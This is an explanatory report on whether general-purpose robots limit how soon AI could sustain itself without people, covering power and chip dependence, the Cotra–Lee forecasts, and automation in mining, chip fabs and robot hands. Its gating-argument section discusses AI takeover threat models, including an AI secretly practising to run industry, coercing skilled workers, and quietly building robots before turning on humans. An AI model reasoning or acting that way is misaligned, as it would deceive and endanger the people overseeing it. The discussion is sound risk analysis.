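# General-purpose robots and whether AI could run an industry without people

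## Why AI systems still depend on human hands

AI systems run on chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and replacement parts. People supply nearly all of this. They mine the ore, run the chip factories, bring fuel to the power plants and repair power lines after storms. If everyone stopped work tomorrow, most AI systems would probably stop within days, and the rest would stop as their hardware wore out. Robots could in principle take over this work, so some researchers treat them as the *gating variable* for an AI population that no longer needs people, meaning the input whose shortage decides whether, or how fast, such a population can arise.

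Nobody has tested how long a continental power grid would run unattended, and two of the more detailed guesses come from articles about zombies. In *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, SDStaff Una, who had spent months in control rooms, considered each type of plant on the North American grid. Coal plants need an operator to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours, so many would shut themselves down within 12 to 18 hours. Gas pipelines would hold their pressure for one to three days. A nuclear plant might run for a few days to a week, and a hydroelectric one for days or weeks. But the plants share a grid, and when enough of them shut down, the others do too, so Una guessed that most of the United States and Canada would lose power within 24 hours. The exact hours deserve little trust, because the column is half a joke and dates from a time when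 coal supplied 51% of American electricity, far more than it does now.

National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) also estimated that fossil-fuel plants would run unattended for a day or less. A small local grid with solar panels or wind turbines, batteries and automatic controls might last days, weeks or possibly years. The article argued for such grids, so "years" is the optimistic end of the range, but a data centre with its own solar farm could plausibly keep running long after the public supply failed.

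Ordinary data centres have less in reserve. Their backup generators have enough fuel for somewhat more than 24 to 48 hours, according to Practical Engineering (2022). They can go even less time without cooling, since a brief interruption can force GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, to slow down or switch off, according to Robb (2026) in *Data Center Outages Are Less Frequent but More Expensive, Uptime Finds*.

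A data centre that survived all this would still run out of working chips. The research group AI Impacts puts the life of a GPU at about five to seven years, so an AI population of constant size has to replace 14% to 20% of its chips every year. The supply is also concentrated. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), one company dominates the market for the chips, another dominates manufacturing, and the manufacturer's factories rely on equipment from other companies.

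The COVID-19 pandemic gave a faint idea of what losing the workers would mean. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Powering Through the Pandemic*, grid operators worried that if enough essential staff fell ill, power plants, substations and lines could become damaged or inoperable. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at most 45 million Americans do work that society cannot do without and that cannot be done from home. The estimate is based on what people need, and 28 million of these workers are in farming and health care, which AI needs only indirectly, to support the people who maintain its hardware.

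### Self-sufficient AI

A *general-purpose robot* can do many different physical tasks without anyone rebuilding it or reprogramming it by hand for each one. Most industrial robots, such as welding arms, can't do this. The best-known candidates are *humanoids*, which have a roughly human upper body on legs or wheels and are designed for workplaces built for people.

A *rogue AI* is an AI system, or a population of copies, that acts outside the control of the people responsible for it. The 2026 International AI Safety Report uses the narrower term *loss of control* for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that definition and lists five "survival dependencies" of an advanced AI: data centres, networks, robots, production, and the generation and distribution of power. Gruetzemacher thinks such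 a system would need all five to operate globally, but might survive locally with only some of them. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that a rogue AI might be impossible to deter or threaten. However, if it still needed people to keep its power on, the threat of losing that power might deter it.

The clearest description of an AI without that weakness is in *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), a January post in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines a *self-sufficient AI* population as a set of AI systems, together with the physical industry that sustains them, in which the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. The industry includes the chips, the factories and power plants that make and power them, and the robots that build and maintain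 it all.

Intelligence alone does not satisfy this definition. An AI might know how to run a power plant and still fail because people had kept doing the maintenance themselves and no robots were ready to replace them when they were gone. Cotra considers this an advantage of the definition, since she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own operations as fast as the technology allows. She also expects a period in which robots are everywhere, a few people still do odd jobs throughout the industry, and nobody can tell how replaceable those people are.

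### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed three thresholds for how far a sector can do without people. Suppose a sector produces Y with people and machines together, M with machines alone and P with people alone.

- *Adequacy* is the first moment when M is greater than zero. Machines limp along without anyone and produce something.
- *Parity* comes when M overtakes P, so that removing the machines would cost more output than removing the people.
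- *Supremacy* comes when M overtakes Y. People have become a drag, and output would rise if they left.

Farming has not reached even adequacy, the lowest of these. Without people, tractors and combine harvesters would sit idle and the loss would be 100%, just as in the year 1000. Cotra estimates that without the machines, yields would fall by well over 90%. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines each make the other more productive. Farming would reach adequacy when machines first brought in a harvest on their own, however small. Parity would follow surprisingly early, because unaided machines would only have to outproduce people with hand tools, who would grow less than a tenth of today's harvest. Removing the people from a farm sector at parity could therefore still cause a famine. Cotra's example of supremacy is chess, where the human in a human-computer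 team now contributes nothing.

Cotra thinks two sectors will set the pace for the others: AI research, and AI production, which includes everything from chip factories and their suppliers to power plants. She expected research to come first. She would not have been shocked if it had already reached adequacy, and she expected parity about two years after adequacy and supremacy within another year. The resulting AIs would learn physical skills quickly, and production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and making enough *actuators*, the motors and other devices that move a robot's joints and tools.

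An automated chip industry could be barely adequate without making AI self-sufficient, however. One that replaced 2% of the world's AI chips a year would count as adequate, but the AI population would still shrink because 14% to 20% of the chips wear out each year.

### The gating argument

Put together from Cotra, AI Impacts and others, the case for robots as the gating variable runs like this:

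1. AI systems run on hardware that stops within days without power and cooling, and that wears out within years.
2. Running and replacing this hardware takes physical work in power plants, mines, chip factories and on building sites, and people still do the parts of it that machines cannot.
3. An AI that lost those people before it had a substitute would lose its hardware as well.
4. The work is so varied, and throws up so many surprises, that only general-purpose robots in large numbers could substitute for the people.
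5. No such fleet exists, and software alone cannot bring one into being.

It follows that the supply of capable robots decides whether, and when, AI could do without people.

Premises 1 and 2 are hard to dispute, but premise 4 is more open to question. Cotra herself thinks a very capable AI might skip robots and develop tiny self-replicating machines closer to biology.

The AI Impacts argument rests mainly on premise 3. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts replied that in a world like the present one, killing everyone at once would be suicide for the AI, and it answered four objections. The AI might work out how to run the supply chain by itself, but until it tried, it would be risking its future on untested skills, many of which exist only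 in engineers' heads. It could practise beforehand, but people would notice an AI making semiconductors or running its own grid far more easily than they would notice a hidden goal. It could coerce or persuade the people with the right skills, but it would need all of them, in many countries, to cooperate, which is harder than winning over a small group of its own choosing. If the AI did not care about surviving, it presumably had no long-term goals, which would also weaken the usual reason for expecting it to seize the world's resources.

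A reader commented under the post that it never looks at the problem from the AI's side and so misses obvious partial solutions. The reader accepted that an AI would need people for some time and thought the useful question was how long. That seems fair. The argument suggests that a careful AI would become self-sufficient before it disposed of people, if it disposed of them at all. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI systems that already rule the surviving humans quietly build a robot fleet and a closed economy, and only then turn on the people they no longer need. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* points out that once people had lost control for good, an AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans. On this view, dependence on people postpones extinction but does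 little to prevent it. The argument also offers no protection against a careless AI that misjudged its own readiness and destroyed itself along with everyone else.

### Three things "gating" can mean

People who call robots the gating variable may mean different things. The most modest claim is that AI needs robots to *survive* without people, which means keeping the power on and replacing chips as they fail. A stronger claim concerns *growth*. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that machines have always complemented human labour, so adding more machines eventually runs into a shortage of people. If AI and dexterous robots could replace almost all skilled labour, that limit would disappear, and doubling the number of factories could at least double the output of robots and chips. Growth requires more robots than survival does, because the fleet has to build new mines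 and factories while maintaining the old ones.

The boldest claim is that AI cannot do *catastrophic harm* at all without robots, but it has less support than it appears to. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, lists four things an AI would need in order to wipe out humanity: extinction as an objective, control of the physical systems that pose the threat, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without human support. He includes the last because somebody or something would still have to hunt down the survivors after society collapsed, which is a different argument from saying that AI needs robots to do catastrophic harm. His team also looked only at the complete extinction of the species, deliberately leaving out global catastrophe and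 the collapse of society.

Those lesser outcomes can still be terrible. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish human extinction from irreversible collapse and from permanent disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but never regain a say over their future. They insist that evidence for one outcome does not carry over to another. An AI that took control while people still ran its power plants would have disempowered humanity without robots, and Cotra considers such a takeover plausible. So AI might well need robots to survive and grow, yet be able to cause a good deal of catastrophic harm without them.

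Even for survival and growth, AI systems' dependence on people could end gradually. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026), which considers machine industry in space, argues that dependence on resources under human control is a matter of degree and is not permanent. It can shrink as machines make more of their own parts.

### Ten years or fifty

Estimates of how soon this dependence might end vary widely. In her January post, Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She thinks that if a plague killed every human in early 2036, the machines could probably carry on for centuries. The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee debated this with her in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*. Lee gives self-sufficiency less than a 10% chance within twenty years,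 with a median estimate of fifty years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never comes.

Cotra bases her forecast on two expectations: that AI will become much more intelligent, and that companies will automate physical industry at the same time as software. She thinks robots today are limited more by their brains than by their bodies. Lee bases his forecast on his experience reporting on self-driving cars and delivery robots, which spread far more slowly than one would expect from their working prototypes. He would allow another ten to twenty years between the first humanoid with all the relevant human abilities and a cheap, repairable fleet of 100 million or a billion.

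They disagree less about the software than those numbers suggest. Lee said before the debate that it would not surprise him if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. He doubts that it would have enough robots to put those abilities to use, and most of the forty-odd years between the two forecasts is the time he allows for building robots that work reliably and pay for themselves.

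## The physical work that keeps AI running: mining, chipmaking, power and repair

Whoever is right about the timing, the robots that Cotra and Lee argued over would have to take on a long chain of jobs, starting with mining quartz and copper ore. Quartz supplies the silicon for chips. Copper ore supplies the wiring inside them and far more wiring outside them, in transformers, power lines and data centres. Machines already do a large share of the work at each step. The jobs left to people vary a lot between steps, but many are maintenance.

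### Mining

In an open-pit mine, crews drill holes in the rock, fill them with explosive, blast, scoop up the rubble with excavators and haul it to a crusher. Mines have automated hauling fastest because trucks repeat the same routes in a controlled area, as Evans explains in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce*, whereas drilling, blasting and maintenance are less predictable.

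GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counted 5,684 haul trucks at surface mines in July 2026 that drove themselves or had the equipment to do so. That was 48% more than the 3,832 reported a year earlier in GlobeNewswire's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector 2025* (2025). In February 2026, LM Neuquén's *Así son los enormes camiones autónomos que cambian la minería* cited a projection that the number would pass 5,000 by 2030, a mark it had already passed by July. But about 95% of the year's growth was in China, and the rest of the world added only about 100 trucks.

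Driverless machines are still a small minority in mining. *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* (Robarts, 2025) puts them at 4.2% of the world's mining trucks, surface drills and underground loaders, up from less than 1% in 2020. Even that figure includes machines that a person steers remotely.

At the most automated mines, few trucks still have drivers. More than 90% of Rio Tinto's trucks in the Pilbara, an iron-ore region of Western Australia, are autonomous, and the Roy Hill mine nearby has converted all 78 of its trucks. These mines show what work is left for people. When a reporter visited one of Rio Tinto's for the BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks*, more than 50 trucks were driving themselves, and around 400 people were on site. Controllers in Perth, 1,500 km away, each oversaw 25 trucks. Rio Tinto also had nearly 40 autonomous drills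 across the region, but people still operated the excavators, loaders and bulldozers. The trucks sometimes needed help too. They stop when they detect a fallen rock in their path, and the reporter saw a couple that couldn't handle a rough road.

Loading the explosives is another job that people mostly do by hand. ABB, the Swiss engineering company, tested a robot for it with two Swedish mine operators in 2023 and called it one of the few manual processes left in mining, which is true only if maintenance is excluded. Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, ranks metal fitters and machinists, many of whom maintain machinery, as the second-largest occupation in Australian mining, electricians as the fourth and truck drivers as the fifth. A country that automated every haul truck could therefore still need most of its miners. In Western Australia, where driverless trucks are most common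 outside China, mining employment reached a record 135,693 full-time jobs in 2024, according to Resources Review's *Mining jobs soar in WA amid talent gaps*. Gold and iron-ore mining were both expanding, which probably masked some of the labour savings from automation.

Underground mines are harder to automate. Li Binghao, who runs a mining technology laboratory at the University of New South Wales, told Evans that they would probably stay semi-autonomous for the foreseeable future. There are already exceptions, such as El Teniente in Chile, where an autonomous fleet works in the tunnels while people monitor it from a city 50 km away.

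### From rock to wafer

Several plants between the mine and the chip factory run day and night with few people for each tonne they produce. Copper ore goes through mills, flotation tanks, a smelter and an electrolytic refinery. Quartz goes into a furnace with carbon and comes out as crude silicon. A chemical plant turns the crude silicon into a gas, distils it and deposits it as extremely pure silicon. A crystal puller then melts this silicon in a crucible made of very pure quartz and slowly draws out a single cylindrical crystal. Wire saws slice the crystal into wafers, and other machines polish them.

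Control systems hold the temperatures, flows and pulling speeds steady far more precisely than a person could. People watch the screens, tend the furnaces, set up the crystal pullers for the next run and replace parts worn away by heat and corrosion.

### Inside a chip factory

A chip factory, or *fab*, builds circuits on a wafer layer by layer, in hundreds of steps. One machine deposits a thin film, another coats it with a light-sensitive chemical, a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto it, and an etching machine removes the unwanted material. For the finest patterns, fabs need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. According to the blogger dnhkng in *The Silicon Leash*, each machine fires 50,000 droplets of tin a second and hits every droplet twice with a laser to produce the light. ASML depends on more than 5,000 suppliers. A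 fab also needs 2 to 10 million gallons of ultrapure water a day.

In a modern fab, automatic vehicles carry the wafers between machines in sealed pods. Few people are present in the leading cleanrooms of Arizona, Texas, Korea and Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *STMicro to deploy humanoid robots to its legacy fabs in Europe*. Some workers in older fabs still push wafers around on carts, which is why STMicroelectronics, a European chipmaker, plans to bring in more than 100 humanoids over the next few years to handle wafers and load machines. Even modern fabs need people to move materials between floors and unpack deliveries, as Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging* reports.

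The larger job is maintenance. A typical fab has hundreds of process machines, and each needs regular, complex upkeep, according to Semiconductor Digest. Much of this is *preventive maintenance*, which means cleaning, checking and replacing parts on a schedule, before anything breaks. Chip companies still rely heavily on manual work and personal experience for it, and workers record much of it by hand, according to a white paper by three industry bodies described in Asia Business Daily's *반도체 업계 "자동화 8년 걸린다…공정 로봇 도입, PM 표준화부터 이뤄져야"*. In a summer 2025 industry survey, 79 people at Intel, Samsung, SK hynix and other companies estimated how long it would take to automate preventive maintenance. About half said ten years, and the average was 8.23 years, or roughly late 2033.

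The white paper blames a lack of standards more than a lack of capable robots. Machines differ in how a robot could reach their parts and how much it would have to lift. Each manufacturer stores data in its own format, and even the packaging of spare parts varies. The survey is small, but its respondents know the work, and they were asked about planned maintenance, which should be easier to automate than repairs after an unexpected breakdown.

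Robots already do some of this work. In 2024, Lam Research, an American company that makes chipmaking equipment, launched a mobile robot arm called Dextro. According to Tom's Hardware's *Lam Research unveils Dextro, a maintenance robot for fabs*, Dextro installs parts that wear out, with more than twice the accuracy of a person. It also tightens the bolts on vacuum seals, which people get wrong 5% of the time, and cleans deposits off chamber walls so that nobody has to wear heavy breathing gear. Dextro can therefore do fab maintenance better than people can, at least on the equipment its makers designed it for, but technicians still control it.

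Robotic inspection is further along. Since April 2026, two of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots have completed more than 90,000 inspections beneath the cleanrooms of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries in Singapore. According to The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics takes Atlas into chip factories in partnership with GlobalFoundries* (2026), 99% of their missions succeeded. Spot collects data that helps predict failures, but somebody else has to fix the machines. GlobalFoundries will start testing Boston Dynamics' humanoid, Atlas, in early 2027, partly to find out which tasks it could do.

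### Lights-out factories and Samsung's plan

A *lights-out factory* can run with nobody inside, so the owner could in principle switch off the lights. The term usually describes production and covers little of the work around it. A factory might run unattended all night and still need people in the morning to deliver materials, change tools and repair jammed machines. For AI to do without people, a factory and its suppliers would have to run unattended indefinitely.

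Most factories are far from meeting even the weaker standard. Robots do about half of all tasks at a showcase car plant that Hyundai opened in Singapore in 2023, according to Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену*. The same article cites a Bloomberg report that Samsung plans to fully or almost fully automate its factories worldwide by 2030. Humanoids would work on the assembly lines, and AI agents would supervise them and adjust the processes in real time.

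In February 2026, Samsung (2026) announced that it would turn all its manufacturing into "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030, with robots to operate production lines, move materials and assemble products. It did not say that the factories would have no human workers. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung plans to eliminate humans from its chip fabs by 2030* had already reported that Samsung aimed to run its chip fabs without any human labour. SK hynix also plans an autonomous fab by 2030.

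Samsung has a roadmap for using robots in its chip plants, or fabs, but the work itself is at an earlier stage. According to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids* (2026), the company showed a video of the plan in March 2026, in which a mobile robot brings parts to a faulty machine and a humanoid takes the parts and inspects the machine. Samsung set up a permanent team for fab robots only in September. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants* reports that the team is still working out where robots should travel and how to store parts, and that it will probably tackle maintenance first. TecnoAndroid's *Samsung prepara i robot per le fabbriche di chip entro il 2028* reports that Samsung aims to bring mobile robots and robot arms into the fabs by 2028.

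Samsung has strong reasons to try. Demand for memory chips is enormous, and Saleem's *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* links the plan to a costly dispute over bonuses. But the 2030 date is about three years earlier than the average answer in the industry survey, which included Samsung staff. The date seems plausible for moving wafers and running production but optimistic for maintenance, and "nearly full" automation could still require quite a few technicians.

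Samsung may not need general-purpose robots to succeed. An industry source told Korea JoongAng Daily that fabs suit rapid automation because their routes, equipment and surroundings are fixed in advance. Inside a fab, a collection of specialised machines like Dextro might be enough. This weakens the gating argument a little, since part of that argument is that the work is too varied for anything but general-purpose robots.

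### From finished wafer to running data centre

After the last layer, machines test the wafer, cut it into individual chips and mount each AI chip beside its memory on a base that connects them. This stage, called *packaging*, uses machines because the parts must be placed to within a few thousandths of a millimetre. People load materials, change the tooling for new products and deal with faults. In server factories, machines also place and solder most of the components on a circuit board, but people do much of the later work of fitting racks, cables and cooling parts.

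People still do most of the work of building a data centre. Electricians, pipefitters and crane operators work on a site that changes every day, often in spaces that other trades have just filled with equipment. Once the data centre is running, software balances the load and moves work away from failed servers, but a technician then has to find the rack and replace the failed part.

Electric power also relies on automated control and human repair. Control software matches supply to demand from moment to moment, and protective switches can cut off a damaged line in a fraction of a second, before an operator could notice the problem. A crew then drives out to repair the line, which may take hours or days.

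### Why repair resists automation

Production repeats the same movements thousands of times, so a company can spend months perfecting a robot for one of them. Repairs are seldom that repetitive. Two pumps of the same model can fail in different ways, and one may have an unexpected rusted bolt. Today's factory robots handle such variation badly. Vedomosti reports that dirt on a part can make them fail, and cites a robot that learned a task at one workstation but failed at the next, where the equipment and lighting were slightly different.

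Access is another difficulty. In a debate with Cotra, Lee gave the examples of climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and moving through crawl spaces to connect them. AusIMM's *Autonomous mining creating new benefits and skills* gives an example from mining, where a worker has to enter a zone full of driverless vehicles to fix a water bore.

Lee's third example is about distance. If AI needs a resource from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines there cannot. One worker in a central depot can't cover a thousand such places, even if each needs only an hour of help a week.

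Escondida in Chile, the largest copper mine in the world, had 33 driverless trucks by early 2026. It is also getting a new truck workshop with 24 maintenance bays, each 24 metres square, according to The Rio Times' *Chile Contractor Wins Copper Mine Truck Shop* (2026). Maintenance there is dangerous. Shanghai Metals Market reports that the whole mine stopped after a contractor died while working on equipment. At Centinela, another Chilean copper mine, a driverless truck lost contact with its control system in November 2026 and fell into the pit. Diario Huarpe's *Camión autónomo cayó en una mina de Chile tras perder señal* reports that investigators had not yet established whether the lost signal caused the fall. The company sent technical crews to find out.

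Lee concludes from cases like these that companies will automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest. For most tasks, a simple robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and more durable than a humanoid, as long as someone brings it parts. Automating most of a job is good enough for a business, but it is a serious problem for self-sufficient AI. If people still do an essential 1% of the work at every mine, fab and power plant, those sites will all eventually stop running when the people leave.

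Still, how hard a machine is to repair depends partly on its design. People designed today's machines for human hands, and they could design the next ones for robots, with standard fasteners, more room to work and modules that slide out whole. Lee himself suggested that robots with poor hands could do most tasks if the world's machines had bigger knobs. The chip industry has started on something like this. Shim, in *Introducing the Korea Autonomous Fab Working Group*, describes a group that is writing standards for part packaging, part codes and the robots that carry parts, with fully automated preventive maintenance as a later goal. An AI-run industry could also tolerate more waste than a business can, and replace whole machines that a mechanic would have repaired. But new designs won't make it easier to repair the poles, pipes and pumps already in place, which will last for decades.

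Yamakawa's (2024) estimate that AI could take more than a century to become completely self-sufficient deserves little weight. *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* lists 21 technologies that AI would need to maintain itself, including self-repair and a supply of spare parts. The difficulty ratings came from asking language models such as ChatGPT, so they mostly reflect what people had written about the subject by then.

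### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Even if robots could reach every bolt, they would still have to know what to do with it. Much of what skilled workers know is *tacit knowledge*, which they have learned from experience and never put into words. Lee thinks it quite possible that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving behind all the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity would take decades to get the fabs running again. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a specific machine from causing a specific problem.

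The blogger dnhkng offers some evidence that chipmaking depends on tacit knowledge. Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC buy the same ASML machines, yet dnhkng puts TSMC's *yield*, the share of its chips that work, at over 90% for one recent generation and Samsung's at around 50%. Dnhkng attributes the gap to decades of unwritten experience. These figures come from a personal blog, and the comparison is imperfect because Samsung had switched to a new and more difficult type of transistor for that generation while TSMC had not. But dnhkng also reports a large gap in the previous generation, when both used the older type, so tacit knowledge is probably a good part of the explanation.

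Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these tasks because automating skilled fab work is profitable, so AI would already have learned what the people knew by the time they were gone. She adds that AI may become so good at learning in general that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee doubts that the profits would be so large. He suspects that fabs have already automated most of their routine tasks, and that replacing the remaining workers would save their salaries without making the machines run much faster. Cotra answers that the main gain would come from building more fabs, since TSMC can't expand quickly enough to meet the demand for AI chips. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, adds that the United States struggles to find enough trained people for new fabs. Lee agrees that more fabs would be profitable, but says he doesn't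 know the industry well enough to have a strong view.

A harder problem, which Collier raised with Cotra, is that thousands of obscure suppliers make the parts and chemicals that chip fabs need. Even if it pays to train AI on a fab's work, there may be much less money in automating those suppliers. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill the gap, much as language models learned coding, essay writing and history at around the same time from very broad training. This part of her case depends on robots becoming general rather than staying specialised.

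Evidence from the fabs suggests that Lee is right about the present and Cotra about the direction. An AI can't learn from maintenance records that exist only on paper or in a technician's memory, and the Korean white paper found many such records. But companies are now trying to capture this knowledge. According to Saleem, Samsung already shares live production data with about 60 partners, mostly equipment suppliers, partly so that they can diagnose faults without sending a technician. Samsung also feeds the data to an AI model. The data should capture how the machines behave, but may miss what a technician feels when a bolt is about to strip.

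Trial and error would also be slow in a fab. A wafer spends around three months there, and although measurements during that time reveal many mistakes early, some appear only when the finished chip is tested. An AI that had to relearn chipmaking would have limited time, because its existing chips would be wearing out. It could survive the gap with a smaller population if it kept its power supply and restarted the fabs within two or three years, but not if restarting them took decades, as Lee suggests.

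### Tasks by sector

In the table below, "human only" means that people do nearly all of the work today, even if a few automation trials exist. The entries describe more modern sites in each sector, and older sites rely on people for much more of the work.

| Sector | Automated | Partly automated | Human only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | Hauling at the most advanced open-pit mines | Drilling, excavating, underground haulage | Most explosive loading, truck repair, recovery of crashed or stranded vehicles |
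| Silicon and copper processing | Control of temperature, flow and crystal growth | Furnace tending, loading and unloading | Rebuilding furnaces, replacing corroded parts |
| Chip fabs | Moving wafers, lithography, etching, most measurement | Equipment inspection, a few maintenance tasks | Most preventive maintenance, unexpected repairs, installing new machines |
| Packaging and servers | Cutting and placing chips, soldering boards | Testing, loading materials, final assembly | Changing over production lines, much of the cabling |
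| Power | Balancing supply and demand, isolating faults | Plant operation, inspection of lines and equipment | Repairing lines and transformers, overhauling turbines |
| Data centres | Balancing load, routing work around failed servers | Cooling control, fault diagnosis | Most construction, replacing failed parts, repairing pumps and wiring |

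## What robot hands can do and what industrial work demands

Most of the work that people still do in mines, fabs and power plants is manual. A robot that took it over would need a good enough hand and good enough software to control it, and researchers disagree about which is further behind.

### What a human hand supplies

A person can pick up a screw and turn it around between the fingers without putting it down. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) defines dexterity as this ability. It takes a lot of joints, and engineers count the independent ways a joint or hand can move as *degrees of freedom*. According to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026), experts mostly agree that a robot hand needs about 20 degrees of freedom to match a human one.

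The fingers also have to press just hard enough, and people rely on touch for that. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks cites an estimate of 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of one hand, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip. Other sensors, in the muscles and tendons, measure stretch and tension.

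Brooks describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory in which a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it. In the first, she takes seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long.

Human hands also repair themselves. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee pointed out that a cut finger heals, and that nobody knows how to make anything that heals like that by ordinary manufacturing.

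### Robot hands in 2026

The simplest common robot hand is the *parallel-jaw gripper*, two rigid fingers that open and close together. It dates from the 1960s, and Brooks says it is still the dominant type. He adds that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use.

In late 2025, most commercial hands with several fingers had only about six independently driven joints, according to the *GR-Dexter Technical Report* (2025). A year later, Pei found that the most advanced models were converging on 20 to 22. Tesla's latest hand reportedly has 22 degrees of freedom, and 25 actuators in each forearm move the hand and wrist by pulling on tendons. *DexRemo* (2026) lists hands priced from $200, for a three-fingered research design, to $300,000, with touch sensors extra.

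The table below mostly uses makers' figures from Pei's survey. The figure for the gripper's strength comes from *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), and the ORCA hand's touch threshold comes from Abuelsamen. One newton (N) is about the weight of 100 grams. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Hand | Driven joints | Smallest force sensed | Strength | Service life | Price |
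|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotiq 2F-85, two-finger gripper | 1 | – | 10–140 N grip | – | – |
| Linkerbot O6 | 6 | – | over 3 kg per finger | – | $930 |
| ORCA, open-source | 17 | 0.05 N when new | – | 10,000 cycles in a test | $1,500–6,100, depending on version |
| Wuji Hand | 20 | – | 15 N at the fingertip | over 300,000 grasps | $16,000 |
| Linkerbot O30 | 20 | – | 30 kg load | – | – |
| Shadow Dexterous Hand | 20 | – | – | – | over $100,000 |
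| Figure 03 | about 20 | 0.03 N | – | – | – |
| Sanctuary Phoenix | 21 | 0.005 N | – | – | – |
| Unitree Dex5-S | 22 | – | – | – | $6,500 |

These numbers are only a rough guide. Abuelsamen found that nearly all published specifications came from the hands' own makers. "Fingertip force" covers six different measurements. Nine hands have a stated payload, but no two makers used the same test to measure it.

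More joints probably help, up to a point. The electronics company Xiaomi studied 1,827 factory procedures and reported that hands with 17 to 21 degrees of freedom were 15% to 38% more successful at holding objects steadily than hands with 6 to 15, with little further gain beyond 23. Xiaomi makes a 21-joint hand, so it has a commercial interest in this result. More joints also don't guarantee strength. One cheap research hand can form all 33 grasps in a standard list, but its fingertips push with only about 2 N, which is of little use for turning a tight bolt.

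Durability is a bigger problem. Pei reports that a warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, so a hand rated for 300,000 grasps would reach its limit in about a month, although the makers may have tested with different loads. Touch sensors can fail much sooner. In the ORCA test, the silicone skin on two fingertips degraded after 2,000 to 4,000 grasps, and sensor wires on three fingers snapped after 4,500 to 7,000, so in a warehouse the hand could have lost most of its sense of touch on the first day. A new ORCA fingertip could detect a force of 0.05 N, but a degraded one detected nothing below 6.38 N.

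### The case that bodies are the limit

Brooks is an expert who has been building humanoids since 1992. He also has a financial interest, because his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors' money.

Brooks's main argument is that robot makers lack data on touch. When he wrote the essay in 2025, Figure and Tesla planned to train their humanoids largely on videos of people using their hands, which leave out how hard a person presses and what they feel. Learning from huge amounts of data had already transformed speech recognition, image recognition and language, but Brooks argues that in each case engineers first put the data into a form that suited the task. Speech recognition, for example, builds on decades of work by telephone engineers on which parts of a sound a listener needs. People have never developed a good way to record touch,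 store it, send it over a distance or play it back. Brooks therefore thought that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

Lee worries more about the hardware. He compares hands to birds. Aircraft outperform birds in many ways, but nobody can build a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can also land on a branch. Human hands may have a similar advantage over anything made of steel and plastic. If so, matching them might take a different kind of technology and decades of work.

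Some of Brooks's case is already out of date. Touch sensing became a selling point for robot hands in 2026, and Xiaomi's hand has 1,500 sensing points. Sensors can also be cheap. One fingertip design costs about $15 to make in batches of a thousand. But little control software uses them yet. Of the 113 studies of learned hand control that Abuelsamen reviewed, only eight had a physical touch sensor on the hand and used its readings to control the robot. Almost none of those eight used a high-resolution sensor.

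Robots have also done more without touch than Brooks expected. He cited a list of 15 challenges by his colleague Benjie Holson, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out, as examples of what humanoids couldn't do. Within months, the robotics company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of these tasks with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, according to Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 5*. Holson then wrote a harder list, which nobody had completed when Binder wrote. Brooks would probably answer that a video of one task shows little about the next, and success at one task does often fail to carry over to others.

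### The case that hardware is good enough

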